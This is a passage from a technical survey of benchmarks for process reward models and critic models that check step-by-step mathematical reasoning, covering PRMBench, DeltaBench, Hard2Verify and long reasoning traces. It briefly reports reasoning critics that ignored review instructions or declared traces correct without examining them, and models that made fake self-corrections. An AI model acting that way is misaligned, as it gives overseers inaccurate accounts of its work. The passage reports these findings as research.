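F1 and F1neg are both harmonic means of precision and recall, F1 for recognizing sound steps and F1neg for faulty ones. Song and colleagues don't give values for the weights w₁ and w₂, saying only that they chose them to separate the models as much as possible. Their published results fit w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the values that Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) state for the same score in *Socratic-PRMBench*.

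ReasonEval-7B, a PRM that rates steps for redundancy as well as validity, shows how the score works. Of 1,000 typical steps in PRMBench, about 843 are sound and 157 are faulty. ReasonEval-7B correctly passes 95.5% of the sound steps, or 805, and wrongly flags the other 38. It catches 21.2% of the faulty steps, or 33, and misses the other 124. F1 is 2 × 805 / (2 × 805 + 38 + 124), or about 0.91, and F1neg is 2 × 33 / (2 × 33 + 38 + 124), or about 0.29. Their average is about 0.60, or 60 on a 100-point scale, which is close to the reported 60.1.

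A checker that passed every step would score about 46, and one that flipped a coin for each step would score about 43. The best strategy that doesn't involve reading the steps is to flag them at random at the rate faults occur, about 16%, which scores 50. Song and colleagues also give 50 as the score for random guessing. A checker therefore has to score above about 50 to do better than guessing.

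On PRMBench, a checker that misses the first faulty step but catches two later ones earns partial credit, whereas on ProcessBench it would fail the case. One early false alarm lowers its PRMBench score only slightly but would make it fail the whole case on ProcessBench. PRMBench also contains almost no flawless solutions apart from the 165 in the multi-solution category, so it gives little evidence of how often a checker would pass a flawless solution as a whole. Pisano and Navigli describe PRMScore as an average over flawed and flawless solutions, but the published figures are consistent with a calculation over individual steps.

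### What the models caught

Song and colleagues tested 25 models. This selection combines the four soundness categories into a plain average:

| Checker | Kind | Redundancy | Circular logic | Soundness | Missing prerequisite | Deception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Critic | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
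| o1-mini (394 cases only) | Critic | 65.6 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 57.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 61.0 | 50.1 | 63.9 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 44.0 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 47.0 |

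The best models scored 15 points below people. The human score is rough because only one person judged each category. Three volunteers each took three categories and judged 50 cases in each. Errors in GPT-4o's labels probably lowered the human score.

Redundancy was harder to catch than falsehood for nearly every model. Qwen's 72B PRM flagged 64.1% of the faulty steps in the confident-falsehood category but only 5.4% in the redundancy category. People found the two almost equally easy to catch. The four proprietary critics did worst on missing prerequisites, averaging 61.6. That fits the earlier difficulty with omissions, since a checker has to notice something that no step contains.

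The ranking depends heavily on the simplicity group. Qwen's 72B PRM beat every critic in the table on soundness and did best on deception, but it falls behind the top two overall because it accepts nearly all redundant steps.

These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 66.8 for R-PRM in a comparison with their GPRM model. That is level with GPT-4o, and R-PRM's 52.2 on redundancy is still close to chance. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which tests on PRMBench, still uses Qwen's 7B PRM from January 2025 as its main baseline.

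PRMBench is built from the same solutions as PRM800K, which could distort results for PRMs trained on that dataset. Pisano and Navigli exclude all such PRMs for this reason. Any advantage seems small, though. One such PRM scored 52.0 in Song and colleagues' test, and another scored 58.3 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

Song and colleagues also made about 5,500 cases from physics, chemistry and biology. They report weaker results in these subjects than in mathematics, but Qwen's 72B PRM scored higher, between 71.1 and 73.7 compared with 68.2 in mathematics. Most PRMs again did worst on the simplicity group.

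### A bias toward approval

PRMScore hides a large imbalance between the two kinds of mistake a checker can make:

| Checker | Sound steps passed | Faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% |

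Most PRMs accept too many faulty steps. ReasonEval-7B flags between 13.6% and 29.4% of the faulty steps in every category, so its bias does not come from one difficult kind of fault. Qwen's PRMs vary much more by category, and redundant steps account for part of their low overall figure. Math-Shepherd has the opposite bias and rejects almost half of the sound steps.

Some of this bias depends on the threshold. Song and colleagues report two results for Skywork-PRM-7B. In one, it passes 30.1% of sound steps, flags 79.7% of faulty ones and has a PRMScore of 36.2. In the other, the figures are 88.5%, 42.7% and 65.1. They do not explain the difference, but a change of threshold would produce this kind of shift. On their own benchmark, Li, Yu and colleagues later found that the same PRM passed 22.7% of sound steps and flagged 93.0% of faulty ones. A PRM's approval rate therefore depends on its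 settings as well as the model, and anyone using one should check the rate again on their own data.

When a PRM supplies the reward in training, approving a faulty step teaches the generator to repeat it. A person who reads only the steps that ReasonEval-7B flags would never see almost four in five of the faulty steps.

### Is redundancy an error?

Under Song and colleagues' definition, removing a redundant step doesn't make the solution any less correct. ProcessBench would not count such a step as an error, and PRM800K's labelers could mark it neutral. A PRM that accepts a redundant step may therefore be judging correctness as it should. Most PRMs also return only one score per step, so they can report redundancy only by lowering the correctness score. ReasonEval-7B, which rates redundancy separately, has the best redundancy score of the PRMs Song and colleagues tested.

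Song and colleagues count redundancy as an error because extra steps use computing time and make the reasoning harder to follow. They suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral labels to make them better at spotting it. This could discourage useful checking, because some of the planted "redundant" steps are checks. In the lire example, the added steps confirm a division and then double-check a multiplication. Reasoning models often recheck their work, and Tsui's experiments with the word "Wait" suggest that pausing to reconsider helps models correct their errors. A generator trained against a PRM that penalizes rechecking might write shorter solutions with more mistakes.

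Circular logic is in the same group as redundancy, but a proof that assumes its conclusion proves nothing, even if every line is true. Someone who wants a checker for correctness could reasonably ignore the redundancy category but should keep the circular one.

### Planted or natural errors

Planting errors allows PRMBench to have about 750 cases of each kind of fault on similar problems, so a gap in scores between two categories probably reflects the fault and not the difficulty of the mathematics. A collection of natural errors might contain only a handful of circular arguments. Planting also takes little work, since a majority of experts doesn't have to agree on where each error lies.

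In principle, planting an error also establishes its exact location, but the sine example shows that a language model can misreport its own changes. Rules are a safer source of errors. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses templates for logical rules to plant errors such as confusing AND with OR, omitting a prerequisite or making a circular reference. The researchers adjusted the mix of errors the templates produced so that a few frequent ones would not dominate the 20,000 training cases. PRMBench's categories are similarly equal by design, so its overall score reflects the designers' mix of faults, not how often they occur in real solutions.

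The main objection to planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from frontier models' solutions to approximate what checkers see in actual use. PRMBench contains some errors that a generator would be unlikely to make. In the paper's example of a contradiction between steps, the planted step begins "Incorrectly substitute x² = x − 1 instead of x + 1". A checker could flag that step from the word "Incorrectly", without doing any algebra.

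Planted errors can imitate natural ones more closely, at least in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each of three models. Their procedure for planting errors exactly reproduced between 95.3% and 99.0% of these errors at least once. Yet models trained on the planted errors did not learn to correct themselves, so closely matching the content of natural errors does not guarantee that a skill will carry over. There are also far fewer ways to make a mistake in multiplication than in a proof.

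Scores on planted and natural errors can differ widely. Qwen's 7B PRM and Skywork-PRM-7B score 65.5 and 65.1 on PRMBench, but 73.5 and 42.1 on the natural errors in ProcessBench. The origin of the errors is only one possible reason. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, on which Skywork-PRM-7B does badly, and its scoring penalizes false alarms more heavily. Skywork-PRM-7B's higher scores for redundancy and circular logic also raise its PRMBench result. Still, a PRMBench score is poor evidence of how well a PRM will find the first error in a model's own faulty solution. It is more useful for showing which kinds of fault a checker tends to miss.

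### Reasoning patterns and tool calls

Socratic-PRMBench builds its cases the same way as PRMBench but sorts faults by the type of reasoning they occur in, such as breaking a problem into parts, gathering relevant facts or combining conclusions. GPT-4o planted 20 kinds of error across six such patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results, leaving 2,995 cases. o3-mini did best, with a PRMScore of 75.7, while the best PRM, Qwen's 7B model, scored 68.0. Li and colleagues found that most models did worse on the early work of restating a problem, dividing it up and gathering facts than on later deductions. Redundancy was again harder to catch than most other faults. Qwen's PRM again tended to accept faulty steps, judging 90.8% of sound steps correctly but 42.9% of faulty ones.

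*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also extends the name to agents that use software tools. It contains 984 pairs of a correct and an incorrect tool call, with the incorrect ones mostly taken from models' own attempts rather than planted. The checker picks the better call, so guessing scores 50%. PRMs for mathematics scored about 51%, GPT-5 74.4%, and a small model trained for the task 78.6%.

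On one of the four subsets, GPT-5 scored 44.1%, worse than guessing, although it was one of the three models used to verify the labels. The small model, which trained on other cases from that subset, scored 86.4%. Some correct answers there depend on detailed rules in the tools' specifications, which a model could learn from examples. One copying tool works only within the current directory, so the agent must change directory first. The researchers also planted wrong calls in correct runs to create extra training data, which raised accuracy by over 22% in relative terms on one subset and made little difference on another.

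## How length affects checking

Solutions in ProcessBench average about seven steps, and those in PRMBench about 13. A reasoning model's trace can now exceed a hundred steps. Longer solutions give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm and more text in which to miss an error.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration and does not come from a published paper. A checker reads a solution in order and stops at the first step it rejects. It rejects a sound step with probability f and a faulty one with probability d. If the verdicts are independent, a flawless solution of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the first error is in step k, the checker stops at that step with probability d(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹, because it must first accept the k − 1 sound steps that precede the error.

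The table assumes that f is 1%, that d is 80% and that the first error is equally likely to be in any step:

| Steps | Flawless solutions passed | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 76% | 83 |
| 30 | 74% | 69% | 72 |
| 100 | 37% | 51% | 43 |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but its score falls because the expected number of false alarms, roughly n times f, grows with the number of steps. With f at 0.1%, the same checker would score 83 on 100 steps, so a tenfold increase in length requires a tenfold cut in the false alarm rate to keep the score level.

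In practice, a checker's verdicts on different steps depend on one another. A checker that misreads the problem may reject many steps in one solution and none in the next, and this clustering makes the formula too pessimistic. In the extreme case, a checker rejects every step in 1% of flawless solutions and no steps in the rest, so f is still 1% but 99% of flawless solutions pass at any length. The formula is too optimistic if the checker becomes less accurate as the text grows, because then f rises or d falls with n. Verdicts are also linked when a problem in a later step leads a checker such as PRO to return to an earlier one.

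### How long solutions are now

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, measured the solutions in two benchmarks and a set of new traces. The new traces are by Nemotron 3 Super, an open reasoning model, on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The token counts come from different tokenizers, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Solutions | Average tokens | Average number of parts | Tokens per part |
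|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, grade-school problems | 264 | 5.2 steps | 51 |
| ProcessBench, olympiad problems | about 760 | 8.6 steps | 88 |
| Hard2Verify | 2,008 | 9.3 steps | 216 |
| DeltaBench | 4,418 | 16 sections | 276 |
| Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026 | 13,025 | 154 steps | 85 |

The Hard2Verify solutions are finished answers from 2025 frontier models, and the longest has over 12,000 tokens. The Nemotron texts are full reasoning traces, including all the exploration that precedes an answer. Checking only a finished answer takes far less reading than checking the reasoning behind it.

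At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, only 21% of flawless 154-step traces would pass. Current checkers seem to do better. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a jury of four open models read all 1,920 Nemotron traces. Each model first listed defects on its own, and the models then debated the lists until they settled on one. The jury passed 1,031 (67%) of the 1,536 traces with a right answer. If all 1,536 were flawless and as long as the rest, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.26% per step. The true rate is probably lower, because some of those it flagged must contain real errors. The jury also flagged 372 of the 384 traces with a wrong answer, but this doesn't show whether it picked the right steps.

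### DeltaBench

He and colleagues built DeltaBench in early 2025 to test checkers on long reasoning. The reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote its 1,236 traces, which cover mathematics (562), programming (373), the natural sciences (154) and general reasoning (147). Automatic checks, such as running a program against test cases, picked out traces that probably contained errors. Annotation cost about $15 per trace.

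These were some of the scores for finding the faulty sections, in percent:

| Checker | Kind | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic, reasoning model | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Critic, reasoning model | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
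| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | Critic, reasoning model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

Even the best checker missed over 40% of the faulty sections, and most of the sections it flagged were not labeled faulty. He et al. also report how often seven of the checkers identified the first faulty section. GPT-4-turbo did so in 57.0% of traces, GPT-4o in 36.9% and DeepSeek-R1 in 29.9%. They do not state whether an earlier false alarm counts against the checker, as it would on ProcessBench.

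Critics did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs performed consistently across lengths but scored lower overall. He et al. attribute the difference to PRMs scoring one section at a time, while critics have to handle the whole trace at once. Longer traces may also come from harder problems, so length is probably not the only cause of the critics' decline.

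The PRMs' lower F1 scores depend on the threshold. In a second test, He and colleagues set each PRM's threshold to reject the lowest 5% of its scores, and the F1 of Qwen's 7B PRM rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above every critic. They consider this result an overestimate because the rule forces the PRM to reject a fixed proportion of sections, though their main rule nearly does so too. By a measure that needs no threshold, the section with the lowest score was faulty in 49.2% of traces for Qwen's 7B PRM and 41.1% for the 72B version.

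Most checkers were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors, where the model chose an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. A reader can redo a calculation, but judging a strategy takes some idea of how the problem should be solved. Calculation errors made up 15.4% of the errors in mathematics, so skill at finding them helps with only a small share.

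All three generators were worse at checking their own traces than those of the other models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own. This fits Tsui's finding that models overlook mistakes in their own text. But DeepSeek-R1's traces may also be harder for any model to check, because only 3.1% of its errors were calculation errors, the easiest kind to catch, compared with 17.9% for QwQ-32B-Preview. A fairer test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with other checkers on the same traces.

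### Why reasoning models did not lead

o1-mini outscored GPT-4o on ProcessBench, 87.9 to 61.9, but scored lower on DeltaBench, 19.9 to 30.9. He and colleagues found two frequent causes of the weaker critics' failures. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to solve the problem themselves when asked to review a solution, and o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ignored the instructions too. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-preview often declared a trace correct without examining it thoroughly.

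A checker that flags errors only when it is sure can still do well on ProcessBench, which gives credit for passing a flawless solution. The same caution lowers its score on DeltaBench, which consists of traces chosen because they probably contain errors. DeltaBench's F1 counts only the faulty sections, so a cautious checker loses recall and gets no credit for the correct sections it passes. GPT-4-turbo flagged sections freely and found 57.2% of the faulty ones, while o1-mini found 22.9%.

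Wang, Singh and colleagues point out that DeltaBench's published scoring program counts a section as faulty if the annotators marked it either as wrong or as "unuseful". A critic that looks only for mistakes therefore loses credit whenever it accepts a correct but unhelpful section. The program also discards any flag after the last section that the annotators marked. When Wang, Singh and colleagues kept those flags and pooled all the sections, GPT-5.4's precision was only 17.1%, although some of the unmarked sections it flagged may contain errors that the annotators missed or inherited.

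The reasoning models of 2026 lead on DeltaBench by a small margin. Under the original scoring, GPT-5.4 reached 47.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 43.4, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo. Wang, Singh and colleagues attribute part of the gain to their more detailed prompt. A smaller open reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored between 37.9 and 39.7 on single readings. Long reasoning therefore doesn't make a model a worse critic, and the 2025 reversal probably came from how the first reasoning models behaved, combined with DeltaBench's scoring.

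### The same checkers on shorter and longer solutions

The 2026 rerun also allows a comparison of the same checkers, with the same instructions, on two benchmarks of different length. The score here is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty parts the checker flags and the share of sound parts it passes. Flipping a coin for each part would give a score of 50.

| Checker | Hard2Verify (2,008 tokens on average) | DeltaBench (4,418 tokens on average) |
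|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, average of three readings | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Jury of three gpt-oss-120b readings | 82.3 | 61.5 |

Every checker does much worse on the longer traces, with GPT-5.4 losing 22 points. These drops cannot be attributed to length alone, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject, in the models that wrote the solutions and in what counts as faulty. For example, a critic that correctly ignores useless sections loses points only on DeltaBench.

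Length clearly caused some of the trouble. Opus 4.6 returned no answer for the ten longest traces in the set, even after several attempts with room for 24,000 tokens of output. Wang, Singh and colleagues left those ten out of the comparison. When checking Hard2Verify, Opus 4.6 produced about 14,500 tokens per solution, seven times the length of the solution itself. At that ratio, checking an average Nemotron trace would take about 94,000 tokens.

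Reading a trace more than once helps, but the gain is limited because repeated readings by one model share many of their mistakes. When gpt-oss-120b read DeltaBench three separate times, each reading found 40% to 44% of the labeled sections. Together the readings found 61.5%, compared with about 81% if their misses had been independent. They also wrongly flagged 38% of the other sections between them, compared with 52% if their false alarms had been independent.

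The arithmetic task on which Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV offers a cleaner test, because researchers can vary its depth and keep everything else nearly the same. It consists of sums over number triangles, with errors planted in half of the traces. In the usual form of this task, a model adds neighboring numbers row by row until one number is left, so a first row of N numbers takes N(N − 1)/2 additions. If a checker failed at a constant rate per addition, the rates in the last two columns would not change with depth:

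| Numbers in the first row | Additions | GoV score | PRO score | GoV failures per addition | PRO failures per addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 15 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 28 | 46.6 | 56.5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |

GoV fails more often per addition as the triangle grows. If its failure rate had stayed the same as for four numbers, it would have scored 63 on eight. PRO declines more slowly from four numbers onward. The simple model, which assumes a constant failure rate per addition, is too optimistic in this case, perhaps partly because the numbers get larger toward the bottom of a triangle, making each addition harder to check.

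Newer models can locate errors quite reliably in some settings. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to mark the errors in failed solutions without showing it the right answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examined 48 of the marked positions and confirmed 42 (87.5%) as errors. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 94%. The audit did not measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes from the same company, may make the same mistakes.

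### Early and late errors

In the simple model, a late error is harder to locate than an early one because a false alarm is more likely to come before it. ProcessBench offers little evidence of this because its errors cluster near the start of solutions. Many are in steps 0 to 3 on the easier sources and steps 1 to 5 on the olympiad sources. Only about 8% of the flawed olympiad solutions have 15 or more steps.

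PRMBench is more varied, and its first faulty step comes at about step 8 on average. Song and colleagues compared how well checkers judged faulty steps at different positions. The proprietary critics did about equally well at every position, while process reward models (PRMs) such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B did better when the faulty step came later.

That improvement does not mean that PRMs would locate late errors better, because Song and colleagues looked only at faulty steps here. A PRM whose scores fall as a solution goes on would catch more late errors but also reject more late sound steps, and this comparison cannot distinguish that drift from better judgment. The types of fault are also spread unevenly. ReasonEval-7B scores 66.0 on confident falsehoods, which first appear at step 11.4 on average, and 50.1 on circular arguments, which first appear at step 4.9. Some of its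 apparent gain at later steps may therefore come from the faults there being easier to detect.

### Why long solutions are harder to check

One proposed cause is "context rot", the tendency of language models to do a task less well as their input grows. Barkallah and colleagues cite it as a reason to check a proof in separate modules that each need only a short input. This explanation fits the finding that critics do worse on long DeltaBench traces. It also fits the finding that PRMs stay steady, if scoring one section at a time relies less on memory.

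A second cause is that steps depend on others far back in the text. To judge step 140, a checker may need a definition from step 3 and a bound from step 57, and it has to notice if the bound was proved only for even numbers. Barkallah and colleagues describe this as holding the whole argument in working memory while tracking long chains of dependencies. One mistake can also affect many later steps. Of the 3,384 defects the jury reported in the Nemotron traces, 927 (27.4%) were extended reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected, by far the most common kind.

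Length also affects the labels that PRMs learn from. Yang and colleagues used two models to sample continuations for the same 1,000 solutions and found that the resulting Monte Carlo labels matched for only 79% of steps. Agreement was lower for solutions with more steps, so a PRM trained on such labels learns from the noisiest ones on long solutions, where it most needs accurate labels.

People have trouble with long traces too. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks*, participants found long reasoning repetitive and poorly structured. Several could not connect conclusions to their premises once the model had corrected itself or branched off. Human labels are therefore likely to be less reliable for long traces, and other checking methods are judged against those labels.

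Longer traces take more computation to check, even when accuracy doesn't fall. *VeryTrace* (2026), which converts a trace into a structured form and verifies each step, makes calls in proportion to the number of steps. The amount of text read can grow faster than the number of steps. A checker that rereads everything so far before judging each step would read about a million tokens for an average Nemotron trace of 13,025 tokens, because the average step has half the trace before it.

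### Wrong steps that do no harm

Reasoning models try ideas and drop them, so the first wrong step in a trace may have no bearing on the result. One of the Nemotron traces in *Reasoning Jury* illustrates the problem. The question concerns sets of whole numbers. A "cousin" of a set S is another set of the same size that shares no numbers with S and whose members pair off with those of S so that each pair differs by 1. For example, {−1, 2} is a cousin of {0, 1}. The task is to find the smallest S with exactly 4,040 cousins. The jury reported three defects in the 210-step trace:

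- **Step 21 (minor):** The model writes that S cannot contain consecutive numbers, which {0, 1} disproves. In step 22 it gives the correct rule, that S cannot contain three in a row.
- **Step 49 (major):** The model argues that each cousin pairs with S in only one way. The conclusion is true, but the argument ignores some of the possible rearrangements.
- **Step 205 (fatal):** The model has found the right counting formula but never applies it to 4,040, and the trace breaks off without an answer.

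In short solutions where the model doesn't revise its work, the first error is usually also the one that ruins the answer, but in a long trace the two can be far apart. If a model makes a slip at step 21, repairs it at once, and then makes the error that ruins its answer at step 205, a strict first-error benchmark would accept only step 21. Someone trying to find out why the trace failed would need step 205.

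*The Weakest Link Tells It All* sketches a definition that would separate them. It treats reasoning as a graph in which each node is a stated result, linked to the results it relies on. The model can add, change or delete nodes as it goes. The reasoning contains an error as long as any remaining node is false or does not follow from the nodes it relies on. Under this definition, the slip in step 21 would count as an error only until step 22 replaced it. The proposal is conceptual, since the paper's own method covers only reasoning without backtracking.

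How much this matters depends on how often models really repair their mistakes. The evidence suggests that many apparent corrections change nothing:

- He and colleagues judged about 67.8% of the reflections in their traces useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer.
- *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. After a model had reached its first candidate answer, its further reflections mostly confirmed that answer.
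- *FoE* (2026) found that models dealing with errors in their first attempt at a solution truly corrected them 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases the correction was fake. In later attempts within the same trace, fake corrections and refusals to correct became the most common responses.

The Nemotron data support the same conclusion. The jury classed only 111 defects as self-corrected errors that did not spread, compared with 927 as false premises left uncorrected. The ratio is probably exaggerated because the jury's instructions discouraged trivial complaints, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgment. Still, harmless slips seem to be a minority of the errors in long traces, and phrases such as "Wait, let me check" are poor evidence that a model has fixed an error.

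PRMs can learn to handle real corrections. Yang and colleagues trained a 7B PRM on 1.7 million examples, which a reasoning model labeled using their rules for errors that spread and errors that stop. They then tested several PRMs on the steps of 800 solutions. Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but only 63.4% of the steps it accepted were correct. For the new PRM, these figures were 80.6% and 85.0%. The test probably favored the new PRM somewhat, since Yang and colleagues presumably applied the same rules to the test labels.

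A bare step number is also a less useful hint in a long trace. Wang, Singh and colleagues had Nemotron retry the problem for each of the 877 traces in which the jury had found a defect. In one version, Nemotron saw its old trace and the numbers of the faulty steps. In the other, it also saw what was wrong and how serious it was. With explanations, it corrected 49% of its wrong answers instead of 39%, and it changed 18 of its 505 right answers to wrong ones instead of 27. Over all 1,920 traces, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.2% with step numbers alone and to 88.5% with explanations. The experiment had no version without hints, so some of that rise may come from the second try.

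## Proofs written by frontier models: Hard2Verify

Unlike most of the solutions discussed so far, a proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a stored key. If a problem asks for a proof that an equation has no whole-number solutions, sound and unsound attempts both end with that conclusion. Pandit and colleagues count about 10% of the problems in ProcessBench and 78.5% of those in Hard2Verify as open-ended.

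Without an answer key, some of the methods described earlier, such as outcome rewards and Monte Carlo labeling, don't work because they depend on knowing the correct final answer. A checker also can't take the shortcut of solving the problem itself and comparing answers. It has to judge every step, because a gap that wouldn't change a numerical answer can leave a theorem unproved.

One proof in Hard2Verify, which Wang, Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, needs to show that the gap between neighboring terms eventually stays constant in certain sequences of positive whole numbers. The claim in step 3 is that every solution of rᵏ + … + r² + r = k other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. This is false for k = 2, where the solutions are 1 and −2. In fact, every other solution has an absolute value above 1, because if the absolute value of r is at most 1, the k terms on the left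 can add up to k only when each of them equals 1. The rest of that part of the proof depends on the false claim.

### Problems, proofs and labels

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025, and their paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. They collected 80 problems that became public in 2024 or later, so that checkers were less likely to have been trained on the solutions. Of these, 39 come from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 6 from the 2025 IMO itself, 12 from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, and 23 from national and regional olympiads.

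GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one proof per problem, without web search or code. The researchers removed proofs with unusable output or with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 of a possible 240.

A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, then labeled every step. They had the official solution as an example of a valid approach and could use software and language models. Each proof went through one round of labeling and three of review. Labeling took 90 minutes on average, and review took another 63.

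Of the 1,860 steps, the annotators labeled 1,080 (58%) correct and 780 incorrect. Only 42 of the 200 proofs are flawless. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but wrote 4 flawless proofs out of 72. The other two models together wrote 38 out of 128. The first error in a proof tends to come after a few correct steps.

### How well checkers found the first error

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on three tasks: judging every step, judging the whole proof, and naming the first faulty step. These are some of the results for the last task:

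| Checker | Kind | Flawless proofs passed | First errors located | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Critic | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.72 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Critic | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.64 |
| o3 | Critic | 73.8% | 46.8% | 57.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 76.2% | 32.3% | 45.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.28 |
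| Qwen3-32B | Critic | 88.1% | 15.8% | 26.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | Critic | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.50 |

Checkers that did well on ProcessBench scored much lower on Hard2Verify. Qwen's 72B PRM dropped from 78.3 to 37.28, Qwen3-32B from 76.5 to 26.83, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 58.0 to 2.50. The drop has no single explanation. Hard2Verify has harder problems, longer proofs, and stronger generators, whose mistakes are probably subtler. Its labels are also stricter, since a true but unjustified claim counts as an error.

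Clean accuracy is measured on only 42 flawless proofs, so each proof changes it by 2.4 points. GPT-5 accepted 33 of them as correct, and its true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower. Small gaps between models in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 and most of the others is too large to be chance.

Deciding that a proof is flawed is much easier than finding where the flaw is. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs, but its first objection was to the labeled step in only 107. Some of the other 41 first objections may be reasonable disagreements about how much justification a step needs.

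### Weak checkers pass nearly every step

The results on single steps show what separates strong checkers from weak ones:

| Checker | Correct steps passed | Faulty steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% |

All five models accept most correct steps, and the weakest accept slightly more than the strongest. They differ almost entirely in how many faulty steps they flag, from one in ten for Llama to almost four in five for GPT-5. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some minimum problem-solving ability to check at all.

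PRMs fail differently. Qwen's 72B PRM rejected 78.0% of the flawed proofs but located the first error in only 28.0% of them, and it also rejected 44.4% of the flawless proofs. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 95.9% of the flawed proofs and located the first error in 5.5%.

Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, and repeatedly found that it accepted claims with too little support. In a proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro for problem A6 of the 2023 IMO shortlist, one step makes a general claim after showing that an equality holds for a single input. The annotators objected that two polynomials can be equal at one point without having the same coefficients. For example, x² + 1 and 2x are both 2 at x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalization.

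Such leniency may be partly a habit, separate from a lack of mathematical skill. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, noticed that Qwen3-8B's written checks often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one case from ProcessBench, a solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the critic repeated the mistake and accepted it. The researchers tried to change this behavior from inside the model:

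1. They had a critic read the same flawed solutions 16 times each and kept the cases in which it sometimes missed the error and sometimes found it.
2. They recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal processing, at the paragraph break just before it assessed the faulty step.
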